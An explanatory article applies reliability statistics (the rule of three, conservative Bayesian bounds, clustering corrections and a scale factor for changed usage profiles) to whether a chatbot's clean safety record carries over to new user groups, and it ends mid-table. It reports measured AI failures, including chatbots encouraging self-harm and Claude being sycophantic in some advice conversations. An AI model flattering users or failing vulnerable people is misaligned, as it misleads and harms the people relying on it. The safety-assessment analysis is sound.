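# Whether a clean safety record in one user population predicts safety in another

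## What is a clean safety record, and what would it mean for it to transfer?

A system has a clean safety record if nobody recorded a failure of a stated kind during a stated amount of use. Developers of AI products build up such records among their first users. After months with no recorded failure, they may want to offer the product to other groups, such as speakers of another language, younger people, subscribers on a cheaper tier, or the general public. They can treat the old record as evidence that the product will be safe for the new users, collect new evidence from scratch, or do something in between.

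OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a recent expansion of this kind. On 2 December 2026 the company opened Dots, its proactive personal assistants, to Plus subscribers worldwide, and extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. At the launch in September, only subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan had them. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports two reasons the chief executive, Sam Altman, gave for starting small: Dots need a lot of computing power, and a limited rollout would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. What Pro subscribers did with Dots in the autumn is surely some evidence about what will happen among Plus subscribers in the winter. To say how much, we need some terms, most of them from reliability engineering, where people have worked on the same problem for decades.

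### Failures, units and rates

A *failure* is an output or action that the safety claim rules out, such as a chatbot reply that encourages a user's suicidal thoughts. Some person or program has to decide what counts as a failure. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual they wrote for the European Space Agency, call this judge the oracle and warn that real oracles both miss failures and flag acceptable behavior. Chatbot replies are hard to judge. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. "No failures" therefore means no failures by a particular standard, and people in another country or profession may hold a different one.

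The *unit of use* is whatever one counts, such as a message, a conversation or a mile. Strigini and Littlewood ask for a stretch of operation in which the software can be said to have performed correctly or not. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a safety monitor in a driverless car, and their unit is one decision by the monitor to allow a planned manoeuvre or to intervene. A single camera image would be too small a unit.

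The individual message is sometimes the wrong unit for measuring a chatbot's safety. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed children or put them at risk. In one, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after a relationship of several months with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single turn crosses a safety threshold. A log that scores each message separately could therefore stay clean, and scoring a user's whole month would have a better chance of showing the failure.

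The *failure rate* is the probability of a failure per unit of use, such as one failure in 100,000 conversations. In conventional software, the randomness comes largely from the users. Strigini and Littlewood explain that a program that fails on a given input will fail on it again whenever exactly the same circumstances recur, so the uncertainty is about where the faults are and which inputs will arrive. Language models add some randomness of their own because they usually sample their words. Strigini and Littlewood define the "size" of a fault as the probability that it makes the software fail on an input drawn at random from actual use, so the same fault changes size if the users change. A chatbot's failure rate therefore depends on who uses it as well as on the chatbot itself.

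### Whose use, and for what

The *source population* is the group of users the developer collected the record from. The *target population* is the group the developer wants to make a safety claim about. For a chatbot, these might be adults who write in English and adults who write in Hindi.

The population behind a safety record is often narrower than the product's full user base. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave. They included only users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and they excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, traffic from outside software and conversations with attached files. They note that their estimates best represent this filtered traffic. A developer who applies such figures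 to all of ChatGPT is therefore already transferring a safety record from one population to another, even without a new launch.

A *request class* is a group of similar uses, such as medical questions or homework help, that we treat as having the same failure rate. The *usage profile*, which reliability engineers call the operational profile, is the share of all use in each class. The overall failure rate is the average of the class rates weighted by the usage profile, so it can be low even when a small class has a high failure rate, if a large class has a very low one.

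Profiles differ a lot between populations. Anthropic sorted about a million conversations with its assistant Claude from one week of November 2025. Software work made up 45.2% of the tasks in India, the highest share of any country, and personal use made up 27.8% of conversations there, compared with 34.7% worldwide. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic found that people in Brazil used Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average. Strigini and Littlewood noted the same variation among users of word processors and spreadsheets. They say a tester can draw up a profile for the average user, but it may not fit any actual user, and the failure rates real users experience may be far from the computed one.

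Deciding how finely to divide the classes takes judgement. Salako and Muhammad give an example of a narrow class for a driverless car running one version of its software: driving on city streets, by day, in the dry, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second. Narrowing a class makes it easier to believe that everything in it shares one failure rate, but leaves less usage to learn from.

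### Why a record may not transfer

A safety record can fail to transfer because the new users ask for different things, because the same request gets a different reply or leads to different harm, or because people notice failures less often in one of the two groups.

Differences in what users ask for are the easiest of these problems to handle. Suppose a chatbot is faultless on code and recipes but occasionally gives a dangerous reply to someone in distress. Among users who are more often in distress, its overall failure rate will be higher even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The developer can often predict this, because it can count each type of conversation in the target population without waiting for one to go wrong. But OpenAI warns that mental-health emergencies are so rare in its traffic that small differences in how it measures them have a large effect on the figures.

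The problem is worse when the same request leads to different outcomes in different populations, and language is one cause. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research on this, including a finding that a model was about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages, which have little training text, as in high-resource ones, even when the user was not seeking it.

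The same reply can also do more harm to one reader than to another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models questions about health and money. Another model rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once without and once with a profile of the user. Answers rated safe (5) for a generic user fell to somewhat unsafe (3) when the profile described a highly vulnerable one. The researchers did not validate the ratings against human experts on a large scale, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but ratings fell for all three models and both subjects. Jiao and colleagues similarly argue that harms that are rare or mild among adults can be severe for children. A child is more likely than an adult to follow bad advice from a system that presents itself as a tutor.

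Narrower classes, such as "medical question from a child", would account for these cases within the usage profile, but a record collected among adults contains no conversations in that class.

A clean record also depends on the *detection rate*, the share of failures that monitoring or user reports bring to light, which may differ between the two populations. *SingGuard* (2026), which tests models that screen chatbot traffic for unsafe content, finds that these models often under-flag unsafe prompts in languages other than English. Several still score well on accuracy because they raise few false alarms, even though they miss much of what they should catch. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, come almost exclusively from English-language media, and such data typically depend more on who reports than on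 what happens. User reports can also miss harm to people who are not users. In a case from Almendralejo in Spain that Jiao and colleagues describe, students used an app to make fake nude pictures of girls at their school. The girls had never used the app, so its maker could not have learned of the harm from customer complaints.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue that raw incident counts mix together how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems and how often that use does harm, and that analysts tend to read missing data as absence of harm. They searched the same database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each a single case, and twelve for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances.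 Most of that increase must come from three composite entries, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. The increase is therefore almost no evidence about whether chatbots became more dangerous.

If failures were poorly detected in the source population, its clean record was always weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Poor detection in the target population instead makes a bad launch look like a good one.

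### New users and new models

A change of users is different from a change of model, though the two often happen together. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats them separately for driverless cars. In one scenario, a car with many fatality-free miles in one city moves to a different city. In a separate scenario, the car gets new software. In both, the question is how many new fatality-free miles an assessor should ask for. Much the same mathematics applies to both, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use "context" to mean the system and its conditions of use together. In their example, the car stays the same and only the season changes.

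The argument for reusing the old record depends on what changed, however. One can compare weather and traffic for a new season or city, but for new software one has to know what the change did. Strigini and Littlewood report that this can be so hard that assessors in some nuclear applications treat any altered program as a new one and restart the evaluation from scratch. Williams and colleagues study a new model with old users by having it write the next reply in conversations that people had with an earlier model. A developer that moves an unchanged chatbot to new users has the reverse problem.

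Real launches usually change the users and the system together. OpenAI told Ortiz that efficiency improvements had made the wider release of Dots possible, and at about the same time it gave Dots the ability to sign in to websites with a password manager. If something goes wrong among Plus subscribers, the cause could be the new users, the altered system or the new sign-in ability, and a comparison with the autumn will not show which. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which failed on Twitter in 2016, also differed in both system and users from the company's earlier XiaoIce, which had won a large following in China.

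### A chatbot with a million clean conversations

In a simple example, a chatbot has had 1,000,000 conversations with adult English speakers, the source population, and its developer has recorded no failures. The unit of use is one conversation. A failure is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, which is close to Mengesha and colleagues' wording. The two request classes are conversations with people in emotional crisis and all other conversations. People in crisis accounted for 1,000 conversations, or 0.1%, in the source population, but account for 5% in the target population. At first, the model stays the same and monitoring catches every failure, so only the mix of users changes.

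The 0.1% is a round but plausible number. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Those figures count users and messages, so neither converts directly into a share of conversations. The 5% is an assumption that would suit a service people seek out when they are in difficulty.

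### What "predicts" could mean

The claim that the million conversations predict safety in the target population could mean that the failure rate is the same in both populations. This is a strong claim, but it tells us little about how safe the target population is. A record without failures doesn't establish the rate even in the source population, because it is compatible with a rate of zero and with a range of small positive rates, whose width can be calculated. The two rates could therefore be equal and both be too high.

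A more useful claim is that the failure rate in the target population will not exceed a limit, set at the highest rate the developer would accept, perhaps one conversation in 10,000. This claim can be true even if the rate rises when the users change, provided the original rate was far enough below the limit. A decision to launch depends on a claim of this kind because the developer needs to know how much harm to expect, rather than whether the two groups are similar.

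The weakest claim is that, after seeing the million conversations, an assessor should be more confident than before that the target rate is under the bound. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues defend a claim of this sort against what they describe as all-or-nothing practice, in which assessors either reuse an old record in full or throw it away. In their method, how much the old record counts depends partly on how strongly the assessor believes that the new conditions are no worse than the old. But the million conversations might raise confidence about the 5% population and still leave it well below what anyone would want before a launch.

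## What does a record of zero failures show about the users it came from?

A clean record puts an upper bound on the failure rate in the source population. The standard calculation assumes that conversations are independent random samples of that population's use and that someone notices every failure. Neither assumption is reliable for a chatbot, so the calculated bound is a best case that needs correcting.

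### The rule of three

Call the failure rate q. One conversation passes without a failure with probability 1 − q, and N independent conversations all do so with probability (1 − q)^N. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − q)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so q is about 3/N. For the chatbot with a million clean conversations, the bound is 3 failures per million.

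Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it to doctors in an early paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983). "The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems" (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats one of that paper's examples. A new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on scans, had caused no reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent's known risk was 15 in 10,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 180 in 10,000 for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's risk. An agent no better than the old one would have had a 78% chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients, so the clean record gives little reason to prefer the new one.

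Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No surgeon in these series had reported a blood-vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 procedures to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. They add that a high bound from a small series means the series was too small to rule out a high risk, not that the surgeon is more dangerous.

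### What the 95% refers to

If twenty companies each have a chatbot with a true failure rate of three per million conversations, and each collects a million conversations, each has a 5% chance of seeing no failures. On average, one of the twenty will have a clean record, even though its chatbot is as dangerous as the others.

The bound has 95% confidence in the sense that, if the true rate were 3 per million or higher, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance. This doesn't mean there is a 5% probability that this particular chatbot's rate is 3 per million or higher. In the example, that probability is 100% for every company, including the one that got a clean record by luck. If only companies with clean records publish them, readers will see only the lucky company's record.

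To estimate how likely it is that this chatbot's failure rate is low, an assessor needs a prior, which states how likely each rate seemed before the record came in. An assessor who initially treated every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would now be 95% sure that the rate is below 3 per million, the same number as before. But few people think a chatbot that fails in nine conversations out of ten is as plausible as one that almost never fails. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for assessors who want to start out neutral, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100% and yields a bound of about 1.9 per million. Winkler, Smith and Fryback complain more generally that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no events have been observed.

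On either reading, the bound applies to the average over the source population's usage profile, and changes if the profile does.

### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies the same formula to the death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to go that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as the average US driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a thousand cars would need fifteen months.

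Testing for more common harms takes much less driving. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate no higher than that. Requiring less confidence also reduces the mileage. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence when it tests components, which would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million.

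The test is also hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would cause an average of three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of causing none. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe 74% of the time. A developer who relies on a clean record to show that a system meets a limit therefore needs either a lot of luck or a system much better than the limit.

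### Adding what the assessor already believes

The RAND calculation leaves out what engineers knew about the car before it drove its first mile. Conservative Bayesian inference can use some of that knowledge. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors have grounds for one. In the conservative version, the assessor states only one or two beliefs they can defend. The result is the lowest confidence that any complete prior consistent with those beliefs would give after the test.

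*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies the method to the RAND case. The main belief is a probability, θ, that the car has met an engineering goal, ε, which is a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. Write p for the human rate. After n miles without a death, the least favourable prior turns out to have only two points. It puts θ on a rate of exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where an unsafe car has its best chance of getting through the test. The confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is then

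θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

With a prior belief of 90% that the car has met the goal, confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. With a prior belief of 10%, reaching 95% takes 476 million miles. The two methods require the same mileage when the prior belief is just under 50%.

The 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, so most of that confidence comes from whatever justified the initial 90%. The paper suggests that, for a car, the justification could be a relatively simple safety subsystem that stops the vehicle and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The assessor could then ask how many systems verified in the same way turned out to be safe. A chatbot's developer would find 90% harder to defend if the safeguards were themselves trained models, since engineers can't verify those by the same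 methods.

The prior makes a large difference for the chatbot too. Suppose the claim is that its failure rate is at most 3 per million, and the engineering goal is again a hundred times lower. After a million clean conversations, an assessor who was initially 90% confident that the chatbot met the goal can be 99.4% confident in the claim, while one who was initially 10% confident can be only 68% confident in it.

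The method has two drawbacks. No amount of clean driving will support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it. The method can also require much more driving after a single failure. After one death, an assessor with the 90% prior belief needs 3.9 billion miles to claim a rate of about 4 deaths per billion miles, while one who treats all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion.

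Winkler, Smith and Fryback would object to the whole approach. They write that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and want assessors to put everything they know into a full prior, partly because a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when used in a later calculation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* similarly warns that the prior that is least favourable for one question, such as whether the rate is under a limit, can be too optimistic for another, such as how many deaths to expect. It recommends working out the worst case separately for each question. For a launch decision, that seems better than using a full prior. When there are no failures, the data do little to correct an over-optimistic prior, so a developer who supplies a full one could get a result that mostly reflects its own assumptions.

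### Failures that nobody notices

These figures hold only if every failure is detected. If the detection rate is d, a conversation produces a *recorded* failure with probability d × q. The rule of three limits that product to 3/N, so the bound on the failure rate q is 3/(d × N). If monitoring detects half of the chatbot's failures, the bound doubles to 6 per million. If it detects a tenth, the bound is 30 per million.

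Kalra and Paddock make the same correction to the figures for human drivers. They cite an estimate that a quarter of injuries go unreported, which raises the injury rate from 77 to about 103 per 100 million miles. The correction makes the human rate easier for a self-driving car to beat.

d is hard to estimate. A developer with some recorded failures could have a second team search the same conversations and count how many the first team missed, but a developer with a clean record may have no failures to compare. People could carefully read a random sample instead, but finding no failures in 10,000 conversations would only bound the failure rate at 300 per million, far weaker than the bound the developer hoped to defend. Planting known failures in the monitoring queue and counting how many get flagged takes less work. However, this measures d accurately only if the planted failures resemble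 real ones, and nobody has seen a real one yet to compare them with.

The formula also assumes that every failure has the same probability, d, of being detected. If a monitor cannot recognise some kind of failure, it will miss every instance, so d is zero for that kind and no number of conversations gives a bound on its rate.

### A million conversations from 20,000 people

The other doubtful assumption is that conversations are independent of each other. The same person often returns to a chatbot with the same trouble and in the same state of mind, so if one of their conversations goes wrong, another is more likely to. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar problem with driverless cars. They say independence is approximate at best in their example of 50,000 decisions by a car's safety monitor, because the monitor may make several decisions in a row about the same approaching vehicle.

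Suppose the chatbot's million conversations came from 20,000 users who had 50 each. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with a *design effect*, which is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. For equal clusters of size m it is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same user. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. Dividing a million by 5.9 leaves an effective sample of about 169,000 conversations, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 18 failures per million. If monitoring also misses half the failures, the bound is about 35 per million.

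When failures are rare, a correlation of 0.1 can describe a very uneven risk. Suppose the chatbot never fails for most users but fails in one out of ten conversations with a few vulnerable ones. If the vulnerable group is small, the correlation within users is almost exactly 0.1. A vulnerable user with 50 conversations would almost certainly have produced a failure, so a clean record amounts to observing 20,000 people, none of them vulnerable. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 20,000 people in the population they came from could still be vulnerable. A tenth of their conversations fail, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 15 per million conversations, close to the 18 from the design effect.

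The two numbers may not agree this closely in other cases. The design effect is derived from the variance of averages, so applying it to a count of zero is an approximation. If risk varied smoothly from user to user with the same correlation, the bound could be nearer 9 per million. The 0.1 is also an assumption, because a developer who has seen no failures can't measure how failures cluster.

In the extreme case, a user's conversations either all fail or all succeed. The effective sample is then 20,000, and the bound is 150 per million. The sample is also 20,000 if the failure develops over a user's whole relationship with the chatbot, as in the companion-chatbot death described earlier. The developer has then observed 20,000 relationships rather than a million conversations, and the bound is 150 per million relationships. Extra conversations with existing users lower the bound only slightly,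 and adding new users lowers it much more.

### When more clean tests lower confidence

Calculating the design effect requires a definite value for the correlation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider an assessor who thinks tests are probably independent but isn't sure. They find that failure-free testing can raise this assessor's confidence for a while and then destroy it.

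One model of repeated testing has two unknowns, the overall failure rate and the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If a failure is more likely right after another failure, failures cluster, and so do successes. In the most extreme case, the system either passes every test or fails every test. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 99.99% chance of passing all of them, whether there are ten tests or ten million.

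*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a follow-up by the same two researchers, illustrates the problem with an assessor who is 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. The table shows the lowest confidence the assessor can justify in that claim after different numbers of clean tests, calculated from the researchers' formula. The middle column adds a 5% prior belief that the test outcomes are positively correlated. The last column keeps that 5% belief, but the assessor is now 75% sure that the system has no faults at all.

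| Clean tests | Independence certain | 5% belief in correlation | 5% belief in correlation, system may be fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 94% |

In the middle column, the first tens of thousands of clean tests make it implausible, as one would expect, that the system is bad and the tests are independent, because such a system would probably have failed by then. But in the worst case a good system has a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, and it too would probably have failed within 300,000 tests. A bad system whose tests all come out the same way fits a clean record of any length, so the assessor's belief in that explanation rises from 5% to nearly 100%.

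The collapse depends on the conservative method, which assumes the good system fails at the worst rate allowed. An assessor who gave some weight to much lower rates would see confidence fall later, or less far. In the last column it doesn't fall at all, because a system without faults would also produce an endless clean record. Confidence then levels off at 94%, since more clean tests can't separate a perfect system from the bad one that passes every test. Salako and Zhao think some simple nuclear protection systems might be free of faults. They don't say the same of driverless cars, which rely on machine learning, and it would be hard to make that case for a chatbot.

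Even slight doubt that tests were independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. In another of their examples, the system has passed 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests were independent, the 99% upper bound is 4.7 failures per 100,000. If the assessor instead assigns a prior probability of 0.35% to positive correlation between the tests, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

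Few people would believe that a chatbot either always fails or never does, but this extreme case stands in for more ordinary explanations of a suspiciously long clean record. Salako and Zhao mention tests that happened to be easy, a procedure that never generated the difficult inputs, and a judge that didn't recognise failures. A chatbot whose users seldom raise dangerous subjects, or whose monitor can't detect the relevant failure, would produce the same record. More conversations of the same kind wouldn't rule out those explanations, so the developer needs different evidence, such as a check that the monitor catches failures when they occur.

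A few failures can help build confidence in a system. If it sometimes fails and then works again, that rules out the extreme explanation, in which every outcome is the same. Enough failure-free use afterwards can raise confidence towards certainty, although each failure greatly increases the amount needed.

### Harms expected once in a hundred million uses

Some harms are so rare that a million clean conversations provide almost no evidence about whether they are possible, even if every failure would be detected and the conversations are independent. If a harm occurs once in a hundred million conversations, a developer has a 99% chance of seeing none in the first million. If the harm is impossible, the chance is 100%. An assessor who began with even odds between these two possibilities would, after a million clean conversations, be only about 50.25% sure that the harm was impossible.

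To bring the upper bound down to one in a hundred million, the developer would need 300 million clean conversations. If monitoring detected only half the failures, it would need 600 million. If each user also had 50 conversations, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, it would need about 3.5 billion. A developer can't collect that many before a launch, so any pre-launch estimate of such a low rate has to be a forecast.

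Rates this low still matter for a large service. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) measures harm as the expected number of failures, which is the failure rate times the number of queries. With a billion conversations a year, a failure rate of 3 per million, which the clean record can't exclude, would mean 3,000 failures. A harm that occurs once in a hundred million conversations would happen about ten times a year.

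## How does the risk bound change when the mix of users changes?

When the share of conversations with people in crisis rises from 0.1% to 5%, the upper bound on the chatbot's failure rate rises from 3 to 150 per million, even if the chatbot treats each kind of user exactly as before.

The method behind that figure comes from nuclear engineering. Engineers test a reactor's emergency shutdown system on several kinds of simulated emergency, and the usual calculation of its probability of failure assumes that these kinds will occur in the same proportions in real operation. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) worked out what engineers can conclude from the tests if the proportions differ.

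### Deriving the scale factor

Write qᵢ for the failure rate in request class i, and pᵢ for that class's share of use in the target population. The overall failure rate there is the weighted average:

Q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

Nobody knows the class rates, but a clean record limits them. If the record contains nᵢ conversations in class i, the chance of seeing no failures in any class is the product of the terms (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ. Requiring that chance to be at least 5%, and using the same approximation as the rule of three, gives

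n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … + nₘqₘ ≤ 3

Each term on the left is the number of failures one would expect in that class of the old record. The classes can therefore share out at most three expected failures between them. To find the worst case, an assessor asks where those three would do the most damage in the target population. One expected failure in class i corresponds to a class failure rate of 1/nᵢ, which adds pᵢ/nᵢ to the overall rate. The worst choice is to put all three in the class where pᵢ/nᵢ is largest:

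upper bound = 3 × the largest pᵢ/nᵢ

With N conversations in the whole record, the old share of class i is nᵢ/N. The formula then becomes

upper bound = S × 3/N

where S, the scale factor, is the largest ratio of new share to old share. Its value doesn't depend on the confidence level, which affects only the 3.

The chatbot's crisis class grows from 0.1% to 5% of use, a ratio of 50, while everything else shrinks from 99.9% to 95%. S is therefore 50. One can check the answer without the formula. By the rule of three, the 1,000 clean crisis conversations in the old record are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000 among people in crisis. These people account for 5% of conversations in the target population, so the bound is 5% of 3 in 1,000, or 150 per million conversations.

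Bishop and Povyakalo also express the change as a loss of relevant tests. The million conversations count as N/S, or 20,000. This is the size of the largest sample with the new mix that one can draw from the old record, made up of all 1,000 crisis conversations and 19,000 of the others. The remaining 980,000 conversations don't lower the bound.

Missed failures and repeat users weaken this bound as well as the original one, and repeat users can weaken this one more because the crucial class is small. Suppose the 1,000 crisis conversations came from 20 people with 50 each, and that each person's conversations either all fail or all succeed. The developer has then observed 20 people in crisis, which is compatible with a failure rate of 14% in that class and about 7,000 failures per million in the target population.

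S can't be less than 1, because if some classes shrink, another must grow, but it can be very close to 1. If the developer had collected its million conversations in the population with 5% in crisis and then moved to the one with 0.1%, S would be 99.9/95, or about 1.05. A record transfers much better from a population where risky requests are common to one where they are rare than in the other direction. The drawback of starting with the riskier population is that the most vulnerable users would use the chatbot when the developer knew least about it.

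### An example with 3,000 tests

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the method with a system that has passed 3,000 tests across five classes. The third class, which had only six tests, then increases its share by ten percentage points, and the fifth class's share falls by the same amount.

| Class | Clean tests | Share of tests | New share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% |
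| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% |

Under the old profile, the upper bound is about 0.001, or one failure in 1,000 uses. Under the new one, S is 51, and the simple formula gives a bound of 0.051, compared with 0.040 from an exact calculation. The two differ because the rule of three is imprecise for very small samples. After six clean tests, it gives an upper bound of 50% on the failure rate, while the exact bound is 39%. The simple formula always overestimates the bound, but the error is negligible for a class with 1,000 conversations.

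If the third class grows, running 300 more clean tests in it (10% more in total) would bring the bound back to about 0.001. Bishop and Povyakalo give a higher figure, about 0.0022, because they assume engineers don't know which class will grow by ten points. Once the third class has its extra tests, the worst case is growth in the first class, which has only 234 tests. Adding 300 tests to every class (50% more in total) keeps the bound at 0.001 whichever class grows.

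The 300 comes from the rule that allowing for growth of Δp in a class's share requires N × Δp more tests in that class.

### More conversations or the right conversations

The chatbot's developer was willing to accept one failure in 10,000 conversations, or 100 per million. The bound of 150 per million exceeds that, and lowering it to 100 takes 1,500 clean crisis conversations instead of 1,000. The developer could get the missing 500 by testing crisis conversations directly, or by collecting another 500,000 conversations from the source population, where one in a thousand is with someone in crisis. Restoring the original bound of 3 per million would take 49,000 more targeted conversations or 49 million more ordinary ones.

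Targeted testing can even make the risk bound independent of the usage profile. With 30,000 clean conversations in each of the two classes, the bound is 100 per million for any mix of the two. The developer would learn more about an unfamiliar population from those 60,000 conversations than it did from its million.

These savings hold only if the test conversations are a fair sample of the class. Staff who write the user's side of a crisis conversation may make it shorter or more explicit than a real one, and so easier for the chatbot to handle. Real crisis conversations are better evidence, but the developer can't ethically arrange them.

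If a class is missing from the old record, the record puts no limit on its failure rate. Suppose children will have 2% of the conversations in the target population, and the record contains none with children. The chatbot could fail in every conversation with a child, so the overall bound is at least 2%, or 20,000 per million, however many adults have used it safely. Nobody would expect it to fail every child, but the reasons for doubting it would have to come from outside the record. Just 30 clean conversations with children would cut their contribution to the bound from 2% to about 0.2%.

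### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The scale factor assumes that all the remaining risk lies in the class that has grown most. An earlier method, from Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), uses an average instead. Bishop described a profile by how often each segment of a program's code runs, divided each segment's new execution rate by its old one, and averaged these ratios, giving longer segments more weight. The average is appropriate if every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault and a faulty segment causes failures in proportion to how often it runs. Bishop concedes that the second assumption is "open to challenge", since the values reaching a segment can change even if the number of runs doesn't.

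Bishop tried the method on a program that decides whether to shut down a reactor, using three kinds of random input. The predicted scale factor was 346 when he switched from mostly mid-range values in testing to mostly extreme ones, because the code that handles extremes had hardly run during testing. It was 0.9 when he switched from evenly spread values to mid-range ones. The program had 12 known faults, and in the switches he plotted, the failure rate they produced stayed below the rescaled bound. Code that never ran in testing gives an infinite ratio, so he assigned it a small positive rate. He advised adding tests for the least-used parts of the program.

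Averaging over code wouldn't work for a chatbot. A language model runs much the same code whether the user wants a recipe or is in despair, so execution counts can't be used to distinguish the two. A similar compromise is to assume a limit on how much riskier one class of conversation could be than another. The table shows the chatbot's risk bound in the target population for different limits on the ratio of the failure rate in crisis conversations to the rate in other conversations.

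| Crisis failure rate, relative to other conversations | Scale factor | Upper bound per million |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 3 |
| Up to 10 times as high | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Up to 100 times as high | 5.4 | 16 |
| Up to 1,000 times as high | 25 | 76 |
| No limit | 50 | 150 |

A clean record contains no failures to compare, so any such limit has to come from other evidence. Rates of a more common fault might help. Anthropic studied about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their personal lives. According to a passage from the study quoted by Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic (too ready to agree or praise) in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. A service devoted to relationship advice could therefore have almost three times the average rate with the same model.

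The ratios may be far larger for rare, serious failures, and they probably are for the chatbot in the example. It is very unlikely to encourage self-harm while helping someone with a spreadsheet, so nearly all its failures should occur in crisis conversations, and the full factor of 50 is realistic. For a failure that could occur in any conversation, such as inventing a fact, the worst case is much too pessimistic.

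### How much do real usage profiles differ?

The developers of the largest chatbots now publish enough data to calculate some of these ratios. In its January report on Claude usage, Anthropic (2026) compared the Claude app with the service that lets businesses connect Claude to their own software. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) tracked daily usage. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gave the company's first country-by-country figures for ChatGPT. The table combines these with Anthropic's comparison of India with the world and the finding about Brazil from Anthropic (2025).

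| Source of the old record | New use | Class | Old share | New share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, worldwide | Claude, India | Work | 46% | 51.3% | 1.1 |
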